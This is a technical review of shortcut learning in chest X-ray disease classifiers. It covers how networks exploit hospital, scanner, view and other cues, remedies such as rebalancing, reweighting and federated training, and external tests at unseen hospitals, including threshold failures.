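A lesion box covers less of the image, but its pixels have gone through the same X-ray detector and processing as the rest. Luo and colleagues show examples where their network missed fluid around the lungs in images that looked overexposed or noisy. Their training images came from a single archive, so the study doesn't show whether boxes would stop a network from using contrast or texture to recognise a hospital with a higher disease rate.

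## Training on several hospitals and balancing disease rates

Another remedy is to choose or reweight the training images so that knowing the hospital no longer helps to predict the disease. In principle, this works for every trace of the hospital, including brightness and texture inside the lungs, which lung masks and lesion boxes can't stop a network from using. It requires a record of which hospital each image came from.

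### How a second hospital helps and harms

Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When More is Less*, list the sizes and pneumonia rates of four public collections. Two of them, each from a single hospital, give this table:

| | Pneumonia | No pneumonia | All images | Pneumonia rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR (Boston) | 16,573 | 226,427 | 243,000 | 6.82% |
| ChestX-ray14 (NIH) | 1,480 | 111,520 | 113,000 | 1.31% |
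| Both | 18,053 | 337,947 | 356,000 | 5.07% |

A network trained only on the Boston images learns what pneumonia looks like at one hospital's contrast and sharpness, so its features may work only on that hospital's images. Adding the NIH images means that the images with pneumonia and those without it both come in two styles, and each further hospital adds another. A feature then lowers the loss most if it recognises pneumonia in every style.

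The harm comes from the difference in pneumonia rates between hospitals. Within the Boston data, every patient comes from the same hospital, so the hospital can't help predict pneumonia. In the pooled data, the odds of pneumonia are 5.5 times as high for a Boston image as for an NIH image, and ranking patients by hospital alone gives an AUC of 0.62.

### Subsampling and reweighting

Compton and colleagues balance the disease rates of two collections by subsampling. They keep all the images from the collection with the higher rate and drop healthy images from the other until the rates match. With the figures in the table, the NIH collection would keep its 1,480 pneumonia images and about 20,200 healthy ones, which would raise its rate to 6.82% to match the other collection. This would discard about 91,300 images, or 81% of the NIH collection.

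Reweighting keeps every image but multiplies its loss by a weight. Makar, Packer and colleagues (2021), in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, use a weight that, for label y and source s, is

w(y, s) = P(y)P(s) / P(y, s).

The numerator is how common the combination would be if disease and source were independent, and the denominator is how common it actually is. For pneumonia at the NIH, P(y) is 0.0507, P(s) is 113,000/356,000 or 0.317, and P(y, s) is 1,480/356,000 or 0.00416, so the weight is 3.87. The whole table becomes:

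| | Weight, pneumonia | Weight, no pneumonia | Weighted count, pneumonia | Weighted count, no pneumonia | Weighted rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.74 | 1.02 | 12,323 | 230,677 | 5.07% |
| ChestX-ray14 | 3.87 | 0.96 | 5,730 | 107,270 | 5.07% |

With these weights, ranking images by hospital alone gives an AUC of 0.5. But the 1,480 NIH pneumonia images now count as 5,730, so a mislabelled one has nearly four times the effect it would have without weighting. By the usual formula for weighted samples, (Σw)²/Σw², the 18,053 pneumonia images are equivalent to about 10,400 equally weighted ones.

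Weights can also lose their effect in very large networks. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, found that upweighting rare combinations failed in such networks, while subsampling the common ones worked. Their analysis suggests that a large network tends to use the shortcut for the common combinations and memorise the few exceptions. The loss on a memorised image is near zero, so multiplying it by 3.87 changes little.

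Both methods also change what the output means. A network trained on the balanced table gives probabilities for a population in which 5.07% of patients have pneumonia. If it gives an NIH patient a probability of 20%, the correct probability at the NIH's own rate is about 6%. A hospital that knows its rate can make this correction afterwards without changing the ranking of its patients.

Makar and colleagues tested the weights on CheXpert with the patient's sex as the shortcut. They selected training images so that 90% of the women and 10% of the men had pneumonia. They also tried penalizing differences between the model's features for men and women, which serves the same purpose as an adversary that predicts sex.

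| Method | AUC, link removed | AUC, link as in training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| Weights | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Penalty without weights | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Weights and penalty | 0.75 | 0.85 |

The combination did best with the link removed. The weights equalise the disease rates, so hiding the patient's sex no longer conflicts with predicting the disease. The benefit of the weights alone is less certain. The ordinary network scored 0.62, with a standard error of 0.066 over five runs. It also scored lowest where the shortcut still worked, so something other than the shortcut must have hurt it.

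### When a second dataset lowers accuracy

Compton and colleagues trained a DenseNet-121 on each of four collections and on each pair of them, for nine labels. They split the test patients into four groups, the ill and the healthy at each of two hospitals, and recorded the lowest accuracy among them. Adding the second hospital's images to the training data lowered this worst-group accuracy in 47 of 108 comparisons (43%), even though two of the four groups came from that hospital.

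In 37 of the 47, accuracy rose for patients the hospital shortcut would classify correctly and fell for those it would misclassify. Better recognition of disease would not lower accuracy for any group, so this is good evidence of a shortcut. With the extra data, detection of pneumonia often got worse, while detection of enlarged hearts nearly always improved. The researchers suggest that a network relies less on the hospital when the disease is easy to see.

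Worst-group accuracy may exaggerate the harm. Its median was only 0.16 for pneumonia, so the classifiers got most patients in the worst group wrong. Adding a hospital with little disease lowers a network's probabilities overall, so fewer ill patients pass a fixed threshold, even if the network ranks them as well as before. This would also help explain why the losses tended to be largest when the added collection had the lower disease rate. Zech and colleagues used the AUC, and their pooled classifier did about as well within each hospital as the classifier trained there.

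Balancing reduced the number of losses, most clearly when every training set had the same number of images as the single hospital's:

| Training data from two hospitals | Worst-group accuracy fell, all images | Worst-group accuracy fell, same number of images |
|---|---|---|
| Unbalanced | 43% | 51% |
| Balanced | 27% | 16% |

Balancing improved 45 of the 47 harmful combinations, but only 33 of those then beat training on one hospital. It also worsened 26 of the 61 combinations that had helped without it, probably because it threw images away.

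Balancing can fail even without losing data, because the marker can still help the network interpret an ambiguous image. Suppose a hazy patch may be either pneumonia or one manufacturer's processing. If the corner marker suggests that manufacturer, pneumonia becomes less likely, even when both hospitals have the same disease rate. Balancing makes hospital and disease independent over the whole dataset, but not necessarily among images that look alike. Compton and colleagues cite theoretical work to this effect. They found that balancing failed most often for atelectasis, where the network's features also identified the hospital slightly less accurately (93% against 99%).

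The hospital also remains recognisable after balancing. A linear classifier could tell the four collections apart almost perfectly using features from any of the disease networks, including collections the network had not been trained on. A network trained on only the central 8 × 8 pixels identified the correct collection 73% of the time, and separated MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert from the other two 99.6% of the time. These two pairs also differ in file format (JPEG versus PNG), so the network may have detected compression rather than the hospital.

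### Testing on a collection left out of training

Compton and colleagues tested only on patients from collections they had used for training or had just added. To find out whether pooling helps at a new hospital, one has to leave a hospital out of training and test on it.

In *On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction*, Cohen, Hashir and colleagues (2020) trained several networks on one collection each and another on all the collections combined. The pooled network beat nearly all the others on every test set. They then repeated the test, leaving the target collection out of training, and concluded that the pooled network's advantage came from training on images from the same source, not from better generalisation.

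The researchers blame the labels more than the images. Classifiers detected enlarged hearts, oedema and fluid well across collections, but their performance on other findings varied greatly. The researchers would not expect this if only the images differed. Their argument isn't conclusive, because small or faint findings may be more sensitive to image quality. More direct evidence comes from NIH images that other groups had relabelled, where agreement between the old and new pneumonia labels was as low as an F1 of 0.10. Balancing label rates across hospitals doesn't ensure equal disease rates if one hospital applies the label more broadly.

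Tetteh, Viviano and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Domain Balanced Sampling Improves Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, trained on two collections, chose settings on a third and tested on a fourth. The mean AUC for four findings was 0.86 when every training step drew equally on both training collections, and 0.82 when it drew at random from the pooled images. The gains ranged from 0 to 0.06. Equal sampling did not balance the collections' disease rates, and the random batches already contained equal shares of each collection on average. Computing a separate loss for each collection may have changed the training in some other way.

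*An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) compared eight algorithms on intensive care records and on chest X-rays from four sites. The more elaborate methods, designed to work at new hospitals, did only marginally better than plain pooled training, and only when the spurious correlation was strong.

A study could isolate the effect of hospital variety by adding training hospitals one at a time, keeping the number of training images fixed, and testing at a hospital that is never added. Studies of sequential training usually don't do this. *A generalized deep learning model for multi-disease Chest X-Ray diagnostics* (2020) trained in stages on data from several institutions and reported that a later stage did not reduce accuracy on CheXpert. The network had therefore not forgotten an earlier collection, but this result doesn't show how accurate it would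 be at a new hospital.

In *The Data Addition Dilemma*, Shen, Raji and Chen (2024) added other hospitals' data to a hospital's own intensive care records to train models that predict death, and found that the extra data sometimes lowered accuracy at that hospital. They recommend measuring how much each candidate hospital's data differ from one's own and adding the most similar first. This suits a classifier meant for one hospital, but is less useful for one meant for other hospitals too, because very similar hospitals add little variety in the traces they leave in images.

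### Federated training

Hospitals that can't share images can use federated learning. Each trains a copy of the network on its own images and sends the updated weights to a central server, which averages them and returns the result. *Federated Continual Learning for Privacy-Preserving Hospital Imaging Classification* (2026) cites a study in which Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues used over 610,000 chest radiographs from five datasets and found that federated training gave better results on outside data than training at one site.

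A network can still learn the hospital shortcut when each hospital keeps its own images. If every hospital takes one training step between averages, and the server weights the steps by hospital size, the average step is essentially the same as one on the pooled images. Predicting pneumonia more often for Boston's patients, who have higher rates of it, therefore still lowers the loss. The hospitals can correct for this by reweighting the images, and they only have to share their label counts, because each weight is P(y)/P(y|s), the label's overall rate divided by its local rate.

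Differences between sites can also disrupt the averaging. In *Benchmark Evaluation of Federated Learning on Multi-organ Images* (2026), average performance on a lung disease task fell from 64.5% to 54.2% when the sites' data had different distributions.

Some federated studies contain no real differences between hospitals. *Federated Learning for Pediatric Pneumonia Detection* (2025), from the company Sherpa.ai, reports an AUC of 0.966, compared with 0.644 for single-hospital networks. But it simulates its hospitals from one set of children's radiographs, so the result is weak evidence about the effects of scanners or markers. *FedAD* is more informative because it uses 10,000 PadChest images as the unseen target.

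### Reusing features learned from another disease

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, wanted a method that works when nobody knows the disease rates or has enough images to resample. Their patients were 1,296 people with acute respiratory failure at one hospital. They made age a perfect shortcut by choosing training patients so that everyone with heart failure was at least 63 and everyone without it was younger. Their recipe has three steps:

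1. Train a network on the 14 labels of MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert.
2. Train all its layers to detect pneumonia in the hospital's own patients, among whom pneumonia is unrelated to the shortcut.
3. Freeze everything except the last layer, and train that layer to detect heart failure on the skewed data.

The idea is that the frozen features describe signs such as fluid in the lungs, and that the last layer has too few weights to learn much else. To imitate differences in image processing, the researchers also smoothed the images of patients with heart failure slightly more or less than the others. They used three pairs of filters, which a network could tell apart with AUCs of 0.73, 0.85 and 0.98. These are the AUCs for heart failure on test patients without the shortcut:

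| Training before heart failure | Layers trained on heart failure | Age | Filter, hard to recognise | Filter, moderate | Filter, easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs | All | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Public chest X-rays | All | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Public chest X-rays | Last | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Public chest X-rays, then pneumonia | Last | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.69 |

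The main result is the rise from 0.66 to 0.84 for age, but the test set had only 111 patients, and the 95% intervals (0.54–0.77 and 0.73–0.92) overlap slightly. Part of the gain came from pretraining on chest X-rays, which the first network didn't have.

Age is a poor stand-in for a hospital trace, because a network could recognise the older patients in this cohort with an AUC of only 0.72, whereas networks recognise hospitals almost without error. The easy filter is a closer match. With that filter, the recipe reached an AUC of 0.69, well short of the 0.82 that a network achieved on data without the shortcut. The recipe's AUC was lower when the filter was easier to recognise, so a hospital with its own markers, contrast and framing might lower it further.

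Compton and colleagues' results give another reason for doubt. Their linear classifier identified the hospital from the same kind of DenseNet-121 features that Jabbour and colleagues froze. A last layer can do the same, and training will reward it for doing so when hospital and disease coincide. The pneumonia step needs care as well, because most of the benefit disappeared when Jabbour and colleagues made pneumonia strongly correlated with the moderate or easy filter. With several hospitals, pneumonia would have to be about equally common at each, so the recipe still requires balancing, but of a different disease.

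### Collecting ill and healthy patients together

It is safer to prevent the association when collecting the data, by taking positive and negative images from the same hospital, scanners and months. The positive and negative images in the Henry Ford COVID-19 data came from the same hospitals and months, and classifiers trained on them did much better on outside data than those trained on COVIDx.

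The period when X-rays were taken matters because hospitals replace machines and update software. Badgeley and colleagues found that a network could partly estimate the year of a hip X-ray from the image, explaining 39% of the variation. If the healthy controls were X-rayed before an epidemic and the patients during it, a network can predict the diagnosis from the year.

Matching the scanner may still not be enough. In the same hip data, hospital variables alone, such as the department, the scanner and whether the doctor had marked the order as urgent, predicted fracture with an AUC of 0.89, well above the image network's. Doctors act on their suspicions before the X-ray, so a patient's route through the hospital already reflects a tentative diagnosis.

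A study can reduce this by enrolling every patient who has an X-ray for suspected pneumonia, before anyone knows the result, and by recording the ward, machine and date. If a hospital sends all suspected COVID-19 patients to a separate machine, those who turn out not to have the disease provide negative images from that machine, which healthy people from a screening clinic would not.

### What balancing misses

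Balancing requires both classes at every site. If a hospital has no healthy patients in the data, P(y, s) is zero for that combination and the weight is undefined. Subsampling also fails, because no selection of images can equalise disease rates of 100% at one site and 0% at another. Several early COVID-19 datasets had this problem. With ten cases at a site, the weight can be calculated, but the disease at that site is then represented by only ten patients.

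Balancing by hospital also doesn't correct for differences between wards. Suppose two hospitals each have a pneumonia rate of 10%, but in both, half the images come from intensive care, where the rate is 18%, and half from a clinic, where it is 2%. Balancing gives every image a weight of 1, yet an intensive care image still has nearly 11 times the odds of pneumonia of a clinic image. The network can use the word "PORTABLE" or the bedside machine's image noise to tell the wards apart and predict pneumonia from that.

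The remedy is to treat each ward as a source, but public datasets often don't record the ward. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of spurious correlations, gives hospital tags and medical devices in MIMIC-CXR as examples of unlabelled groups. *SpurCon* (2026) infers group labels from a few example images for each value of the shortcut. An expert picks these images, and so has to know which shortcut to look for. The method averages the network's features for each set and gives every other image the label of the set with the most similar average.

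*Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations* (2021) uses the outer border of each image, instead of labels, as a stand-in for the scanner and computes weights from it. The method was 61% accurate on pneumonia in mixed CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR images, a large improvement on ordinary training. The border contains no lung, but it may show the patient's shoulders or build, so the weights can also remove differences unrelated to the scanner.

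Removing one association can leave others in place. Fay (2025), in *MIMM-X*, made sex a shortcut for fluid around the lungs and also controlled for age and other lung diseases, because both can bias a classifier in the same way. Balancing many variables at once soon leaves too few patients in each group. A hospital with three scanners, four wards and two views has 24 combinations, and the NIH's 1,480 pneumonia images would average 62 in each. Some combinations would probably have none, and their weights would again be undefined.

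## Accuracy at hospitals the classifier has not seen

Most hospitals that install a classifier supplied none of its training images, so the external score matters more to them than the internal one. Early COVID-19 research rarely measured that score well. In *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate for COVID-19*, Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2021) reviewed 62 studies and judged most of the models to be at high risk of bias. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays*, which retrained many of the same designs on hospital data, lists the main faults as unsuitable training data, inadequate external tests and a lack of results for separate groups of patients.

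### Ten COVID-19 networks retrained on NHS images

The benchmark's training images came from a national database of 26 British hospitals. The researchers removed every image from the Leeds area, which left 25 hospitals, and used a separate Leeds collection as an external test. A second external test came from a hospital in Granada, Spain. The training set had 20,515 examinations, 8,337 of them positive for COVID-19. An image counted as positive if the patient had a positive PCR test between 14 days before and 28 days after the image was taken.

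The ten networks had between half a million and 87 million weights. They included a vision transformer, an ensemble and two designs that learn partly without disease labels. Each was trained five times on different parts of the data. The best was Xception, a convolutional network pretrained on everyday photographs.

| | Internal test | Leeds | Granada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 824 | 11,204 | 852 |
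| Share with COVID-19 | 33% | 16% | 50% |
| AUC, average of the ten networks | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| AUC, range | 0.63–0.75 | 0.65–0.78 | 0.59–0.71 |
| AUC, Xception | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Precision, Xception | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.86 |
| Recall, Xception | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.30 |

Many of the original publications reported AUCs above 0.90, but none of the retrained networks exceeded 0.75, even in the internal test. The ill and healthy patients used for retraining came from the same national database, so recognising an image's source presumably helped less. The task was also harder, because a patient can test positive and still have normal-looking lungs.

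The AUC hardly fell at Leeds. Xception's precision dropped from 0.53 to 0.34, but the lower disease rate explains this. With the internal test's recall and false-positive rate, precision at a disease rate of 16% would be about 0.30. In Granada the AUC fell moderately and recall fell sharply, so the network missed 70% of the COVID-19 patients.

The researchers then retrained the three best networks on images cropped to the smallest box around the lungs. Cropping slightly lowered the AUC in Leeds (from 0.78 to 0.77 for Xception) and slightly raised it in Granada for two of the three networks. Manual checks showed that the crops preserved the lungs, so the researchers attribute the lower AUC in Leeds to the removal of shortcuts such as text annotations. If they are right, those shortcuts also helped the networks classify the Leeds images. The gain in Granada may also have occurred because the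 collection's compilers had cropped the Granada images before releasing them, so the cropped training images resembled them more.

Cropping made some errors more common. Among Leeds patients with known pneumonia status, Xception's error rate on other pneumonia rose from 0.40 to 0.51, and the cropped version produced more false alarms on AP views.

Saliency maps of correct COVID-19 diagnoses highlighted the lower lungs and the edges of the heart, but also monitor wires, breathing tubes, implanted ports and text. Cropping removed most of the text, but the maps still highlighted devices lying over the chest and signs of general health such as bone density.

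### Seven networks across four public collections

Rafferty and Rajan tested transfer more broadly. They trained seven convolutional networks on each of four collections and tested each network on all four, using PA views only and six labels: no finding, pneumonia, collapsed lung, enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs, and masses or nodules, which they grouped as lung cancer. These are the AUCs, averaged over the labels and then over the seven networks:

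| Trained on | Tested on CheXpert | MIMIC-CXR | ChestX-ray14 | PadChest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | **0.81** | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.52 | **0.86** | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| ChestX-ray14 | 0.51 | 0.62 | **0.90** | 0.82 |
| PadChest | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.81 | **0.94** |

No architecture did well on every dataset. DenseNet-161 had the best internal AUC on three of the four datasets, but after training on MIMIC-CXR it scored 0.50 on CheXpert and 0.48 on ChestX-ray14. Rafferty and Rajan conclude that the pair of training and test datasets matters more than the choice of network.

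Their table only partly supports this. When trained on MIMIC-CXR and tested on PadChest, ResNet101 scored 0.86 and the closely related ResNeXt101 scored 0.49. When trained on CheXpert and tested on PadChest, ResNet101 scored 0.88, higher than its internal score of 0.82. They trained each network only once, so it is unknown how much of this spread would recur in a second run.

The near-chance results are also hard to attribute to hospitals alone. Software with the same rules labelled both MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, and large hearts and pools of fluid look much the same in Boston and at Stanford. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* reported a far smaller drop between the same collections. Its DenseNet-121, trained on NIH images, had an average AUC over eight findings of 0.857 internally and 0.824 on CheXpert images that radiologists had labelled. On a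 Vietnamese collection, VinDr-CXR, the average over ten findings rose from 0.829 internally to 0.893. That study used all frontal views and many more training images, which may account for part of the difference. Errors in scaling the images or matching the labels could also push an AUC to 0.5, and repeating the runs would be a first step towards checking for them.

### Foundation models and commercial products

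Starting from a stronger pretrained network seems compatible with good transfer. *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (2025) trained networks on 153,255 MIMIC-CXR images and tested them on seven labels in ChestX-ray14 and CheXpert. Some networks started from DINOv3, which Meta pretrained on unlabelled photographs, and others had different starting points. The AUC dropped by only 0.009 to 0.027 across five configurations. For a ConvNeXt-B network with DINOv3, it fell from 0.793 to 0.783 on ChestX-ray14.

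Pretraining may not be the reason, however. Rafferty and Rajan's ConvNeXt-B also lost little between these two collections, from 0.760 to 0.741, though it fell to 0.582 on CheXpert. A drop of 0.01 doesn't mean high accuracy, since 0.783 is well below what some older networks score on their own hospital's images.

It can be unclear whether a test of a foundation model is external. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026), an audit of tuberculosis screening, notes that CheXficient's developers included VinDr-CXR in its training data, so its score on that collection isn't independent. For other models, no public record shows whether the test images were used in training. According to Pedersen and colleagues, MedCLIP's pretraining data included the RSNA set of NIH images, so testing it on ChestX-ray14, also from the NIH, is not a test at a new hospital.

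The tuberculosis audit also included an ordinary ResNet-50, which was nearly perfect on held-out images from its own source but much worse on two outside collections. The researchers then removed training images that might be duplicates of test images and retrained the model. Results on the outside collections improved by amounts that varied between random seeds, but large gaps remained.

Commercial products are harder to compare this way because a hospital testing one has no internal score to compare with its own result. The tests also use different reference standards. *Evaluating the Diagnostic Accuracy of an Artificial Intelligence Tool for Pulmonary Abnormalities* compared a product called ChestEye with radiologists' reports in São Paulo, while *Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography* checked two unnamed products against CT scans of the same patients. Of the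 3,573 abnormalities on CT, radiologists could see 1,981 (55%) on the paired radiograph, and the study calculated sensitivity using only those. A product that found 80% of the visible abnormalities and none of the others would have a sensitivity of 0.80 by this method, but 0.44 if every CT finding counted.

One of the two products was more sensitive for fractures, nodules and fluid, and the other was more specific for all three, so they may differ partly in where their makers set the threshold. *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system* (Basar, Seker and colleagues, 2026) examined a product at its default thresholds in two countries, which is closer to how a hospital would first use it.

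### Internal and external scores with and without a fix

The table collects experiments that report both scores for a repaired network and for a comparison network.

| Fix | Trained on, tested on | Score | Comparison, internal | Comparison, external | Repaired, internal | Repaired, external | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung masks and histogram equalisation | COVIDx, Chinese hospitals | AUC | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.92 | 0.65 | Trivedi and colleagues |
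| Gradient reversal on the source | COVIDx, Chinese hospitals | AUC | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.68 | Trivedi and colleagues |
| Adversary on the view | CheXpert, MIMIC-CXR | AUC | 0.791 | 0.703 | 0.747 | 0.739 | Janizek and colleagues |
| Correction by frequency band | One tuberculosis site, six others | F1 | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.81 | 0.72 | Kim and colleagues |
| Boxes around lesions (pneumonia) | One archive, PadChest | AUC | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.83 | Luo and colleagues |
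| Relevance penalty (tuberculosis) | Two pooled collections, two others | F1 | Above 0.985 | 0.566 | 0.974 | 0.738 | Bassi and colleagues |
| Equal pneumonia rates | NIH and Mount Sinai, Indiana | AUC | 0.899 | 0.641 | 0.739 | 0.732 | Zech and colleagues |
| Ill and healthy patients from the same hospitals | COVIDx or Henry Ford, University of Wisconsin | AUC | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.77 | Zhang and colleagues |

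This table does not reliably rank the fixes. The comparison networks had very different shortcuts available to them before any fix. In COVIDx, an image's source nearly determines the diagnosis, so a network trained on it has a strong shortcut to remove, whereas in CheXpert the view is only a weak predictor of pneumonia. Trivedi and colleagues' scores are averages over three diagnoses, two of which share a source. The differences in the two F1 rows may partly reflect a change in how well the old threshold fits.

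Several rows also compare models that differ in more than the fix. Luo and colleagues' detector received larger images than their classifier, and Zhang and colleagues compared networks trained on different patients. The Indiana test has only 39 pneumonia cases. The table has no row for painting over markers because the recent studies of that fix did not test disease classifiers.

The external column is best read first, because the gap between the internal and external scores can also narrow when the internal score falls. A lower internal score accounts for part of the narrowing with the adversary on the view.

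### Separating the causes of a drop

A drop in accuracy at a new hospital does not prove that the classifier relied on a shortcut, though it is often taken as proof, because most external tests change several things at once. The best evidence that a shortcut caused the drop comes from experiments that change only one thing, such as Zech and colleagues' cohorts, which differed only in the pneumonia rates at the two hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues came close to this by relabelling their Spanish images, which barely reduced the drop.

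A hospital's mix of patients can lower a classifier's accuracy even if the classifier uses no shortcut. For a subset of Leeds patients in the COVID-19 benchmark, records showed whether they had another kind of pneumonia. Among those who did not, Xception's AUC was 0.88, compared with 0.78 for all Leeds patients. The hospital and network were the same, and only the mix of patients differed. Precision rose from 0.34 to 0.98, but the published scores imply that nearly 90% of the images in this subset were positive, which would raise any classifier's precision. The AUC also varied with smoking history, from 0.79 for people who had never smoked to 0.73 for former smokers and 0.51 for current smokers. It would therefore be lower at a hospital with many smokers than it was in Leeds.

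The labelling rules also differed between Britain and Granada. The British window for a positive test was six weeks long, while in Granada the test had to fall within 24 hours of the X-ray. In the British internal test, false alarms were most frequent for images taken one to five days outside the window. Some of those patients probably already had, or still had, signs of the disease, so the network may have been right and the label wrong. Better labels can also raise the measured accuracy and hide a loss. This may explain the rise in AUC on VinDr-CXR, where five radiologists agreed on each label, whereas software had labelled the NIH images.

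Severity had the most visible effect. Radiologists had graded the Granada patients, and Xception missed 99% of those with a positive test but a normal image, about 94% of mild cases, about 70% of moderate ones and 33% of severe ones. Two hospitals with identical scanners could therefore report very different recall for the same network, about 0.06 if every patient were a mild case and about 0.67 if every patient were a severe one. To separate severity from the other causes, a study has to have the images graded and report results for each grade.

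All these causes acted together in Granada. Every image there was a PA view from one type of scanner and had been selected and cropped by hand. The published figures are not enough to separate the causes' contributions to the average AUC loss of 0.06.

### When the ranking holds and the threshold fails

The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If a new hospital's contrast lowers every patient's log odds by 2, a patient who would have scored 60% scores 17%. The order and the AUC stay the same, but at a threshold of 50% the classifier now misses that patient.

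*Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* tested a DenseNet-121 on CheXpert, using thresholds chosen to maximise F1 for each finding on NIH data. Sensitivity for oedema fell from 0.424 on NIH test images to 0.008 on CheXpert, where the network flagged only one of the 121 patients with oedema. Yet its AUC for oedema on CheXpert was 0.83. If scores are roughly normally distributed, with the same spread at both hospitals, a downward shift of 2.2 standard deviations in the scores of patients with oedema is enough to produce this fall. For enlarged hearts, sensitivity fell from 0.409 to 0.136, and the AUC on CheXpert was again above 0.82.

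Thresholds carried over to a new hospital can also produce too many false positives. Rafferty and Rajan's ResNet50, trained on ChestX-ray14, had an average AUC of 0.914 internally and 0.882 on PadChest. With the same thresholds, sensitivity rose from 0.808 to 0.982 on PadChest and specificity fell from 0.755 to 0.175, so the model flagged most people who did not have the finding. They also stress the drop in F1, but their internal F1 scores seem too high for the sensitivities and specificities they published, so the AUC and specificity are safer to rely on.

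Some image–text models have no usable default threshold. Pedersen and colleagues cite tests of three such models, used without further training. The models' probabilities clustered around 0.5, although two of the three had normal AUCs for the task.

This cause is the easiest to repair. A hospital can use its own labelled images to choose a new threshold without retraining the network, but it needs images from enough ill patients. With 50, an estimated sensitivity of 0.80 has a margin of error of about ±0.11. A new threshold can't correct a classifier that fails to rank ill patients above healthy ones.

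The same study tested whether a hospital without labelled images could spot errors by looking at saliency maps, and found that wrong flags usually had maps about as plausible as correct ones. It measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest, for 303,768 decisions per network. On VinDr-CXR, 57% of the DenseNet-121's flags were false. Keeping the half of the flags furthest above the threshold reduced this to 42%, while keeping the half with the most concentrated maps reduced it only to 50%. At the NIH, selecting flags by their maps gave slightly worse results than keeping every flag.

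### Shortcuts that work at both hospitals

A small drop in accuracy at a new hospital, or none, does not prove that a classifier recognises disease. Suppose two hospitals both take AP views of 80% of their pneumonia patients and 30% of everyone else. A classifier that scores every AP image above every PA image, and uses nothing in the lungs, would have an AUC of 0.75 at each hospital, so testing it at the second would show no drop. It would still give low scores to pneumonia patients who are well enough to stand for a PA view.

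This association was weaker in the British training data, where AP views made up 83% of COVID-19 images and 65% of the others. Ranking images by view alone would give an AUC of 0.59. Xception produced more false positives on AP images in Leeds, which would be expected if it had learned the association, although people X-rayed in bed also tend to have more wrong with their lungs.

A classifier's reliance on sex can carry over in the same way. In the British training data, men made up 61% of COVID-19 images and 58% of the others. In Leeds, the figures were 61% and 53%. Giving men higher scores would raise the AUC a little in both places. The networks did miss more women than men with COVID-19 in Leeds, but the researchers suggest that the men may have been more severely ill.

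The date of the X-ray is a less obvious candidate. In both the training data and the Leeds data, every image from before 2019 counted as negative. A network that could recognise older images might have used their age as evidence against COVID-19, which would have improved its score on the Leeds test.

DeGrave and colleagues found that patient positioning, view and sex were all cues that could carry over between their two COVID-19 datasets. Chest drains, a cue for collapsed lungs, also carry over between datasets. Pedersen and colleagues cite an experiment by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues in which a network trained on NIH images had an AUC of 0.94 for patients with drains and 0.77 for those without.

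Researchers can expose such a shortcut by splitting the external test set according to the suspected trait and calculating the AUC within each part, such as patients without drains, women, or people X-rayed standing. They can also test at a hospital where the association is absent, as it was for the view in Granada. Every patient there had a PA image, so the view could not help the classifier rank them.
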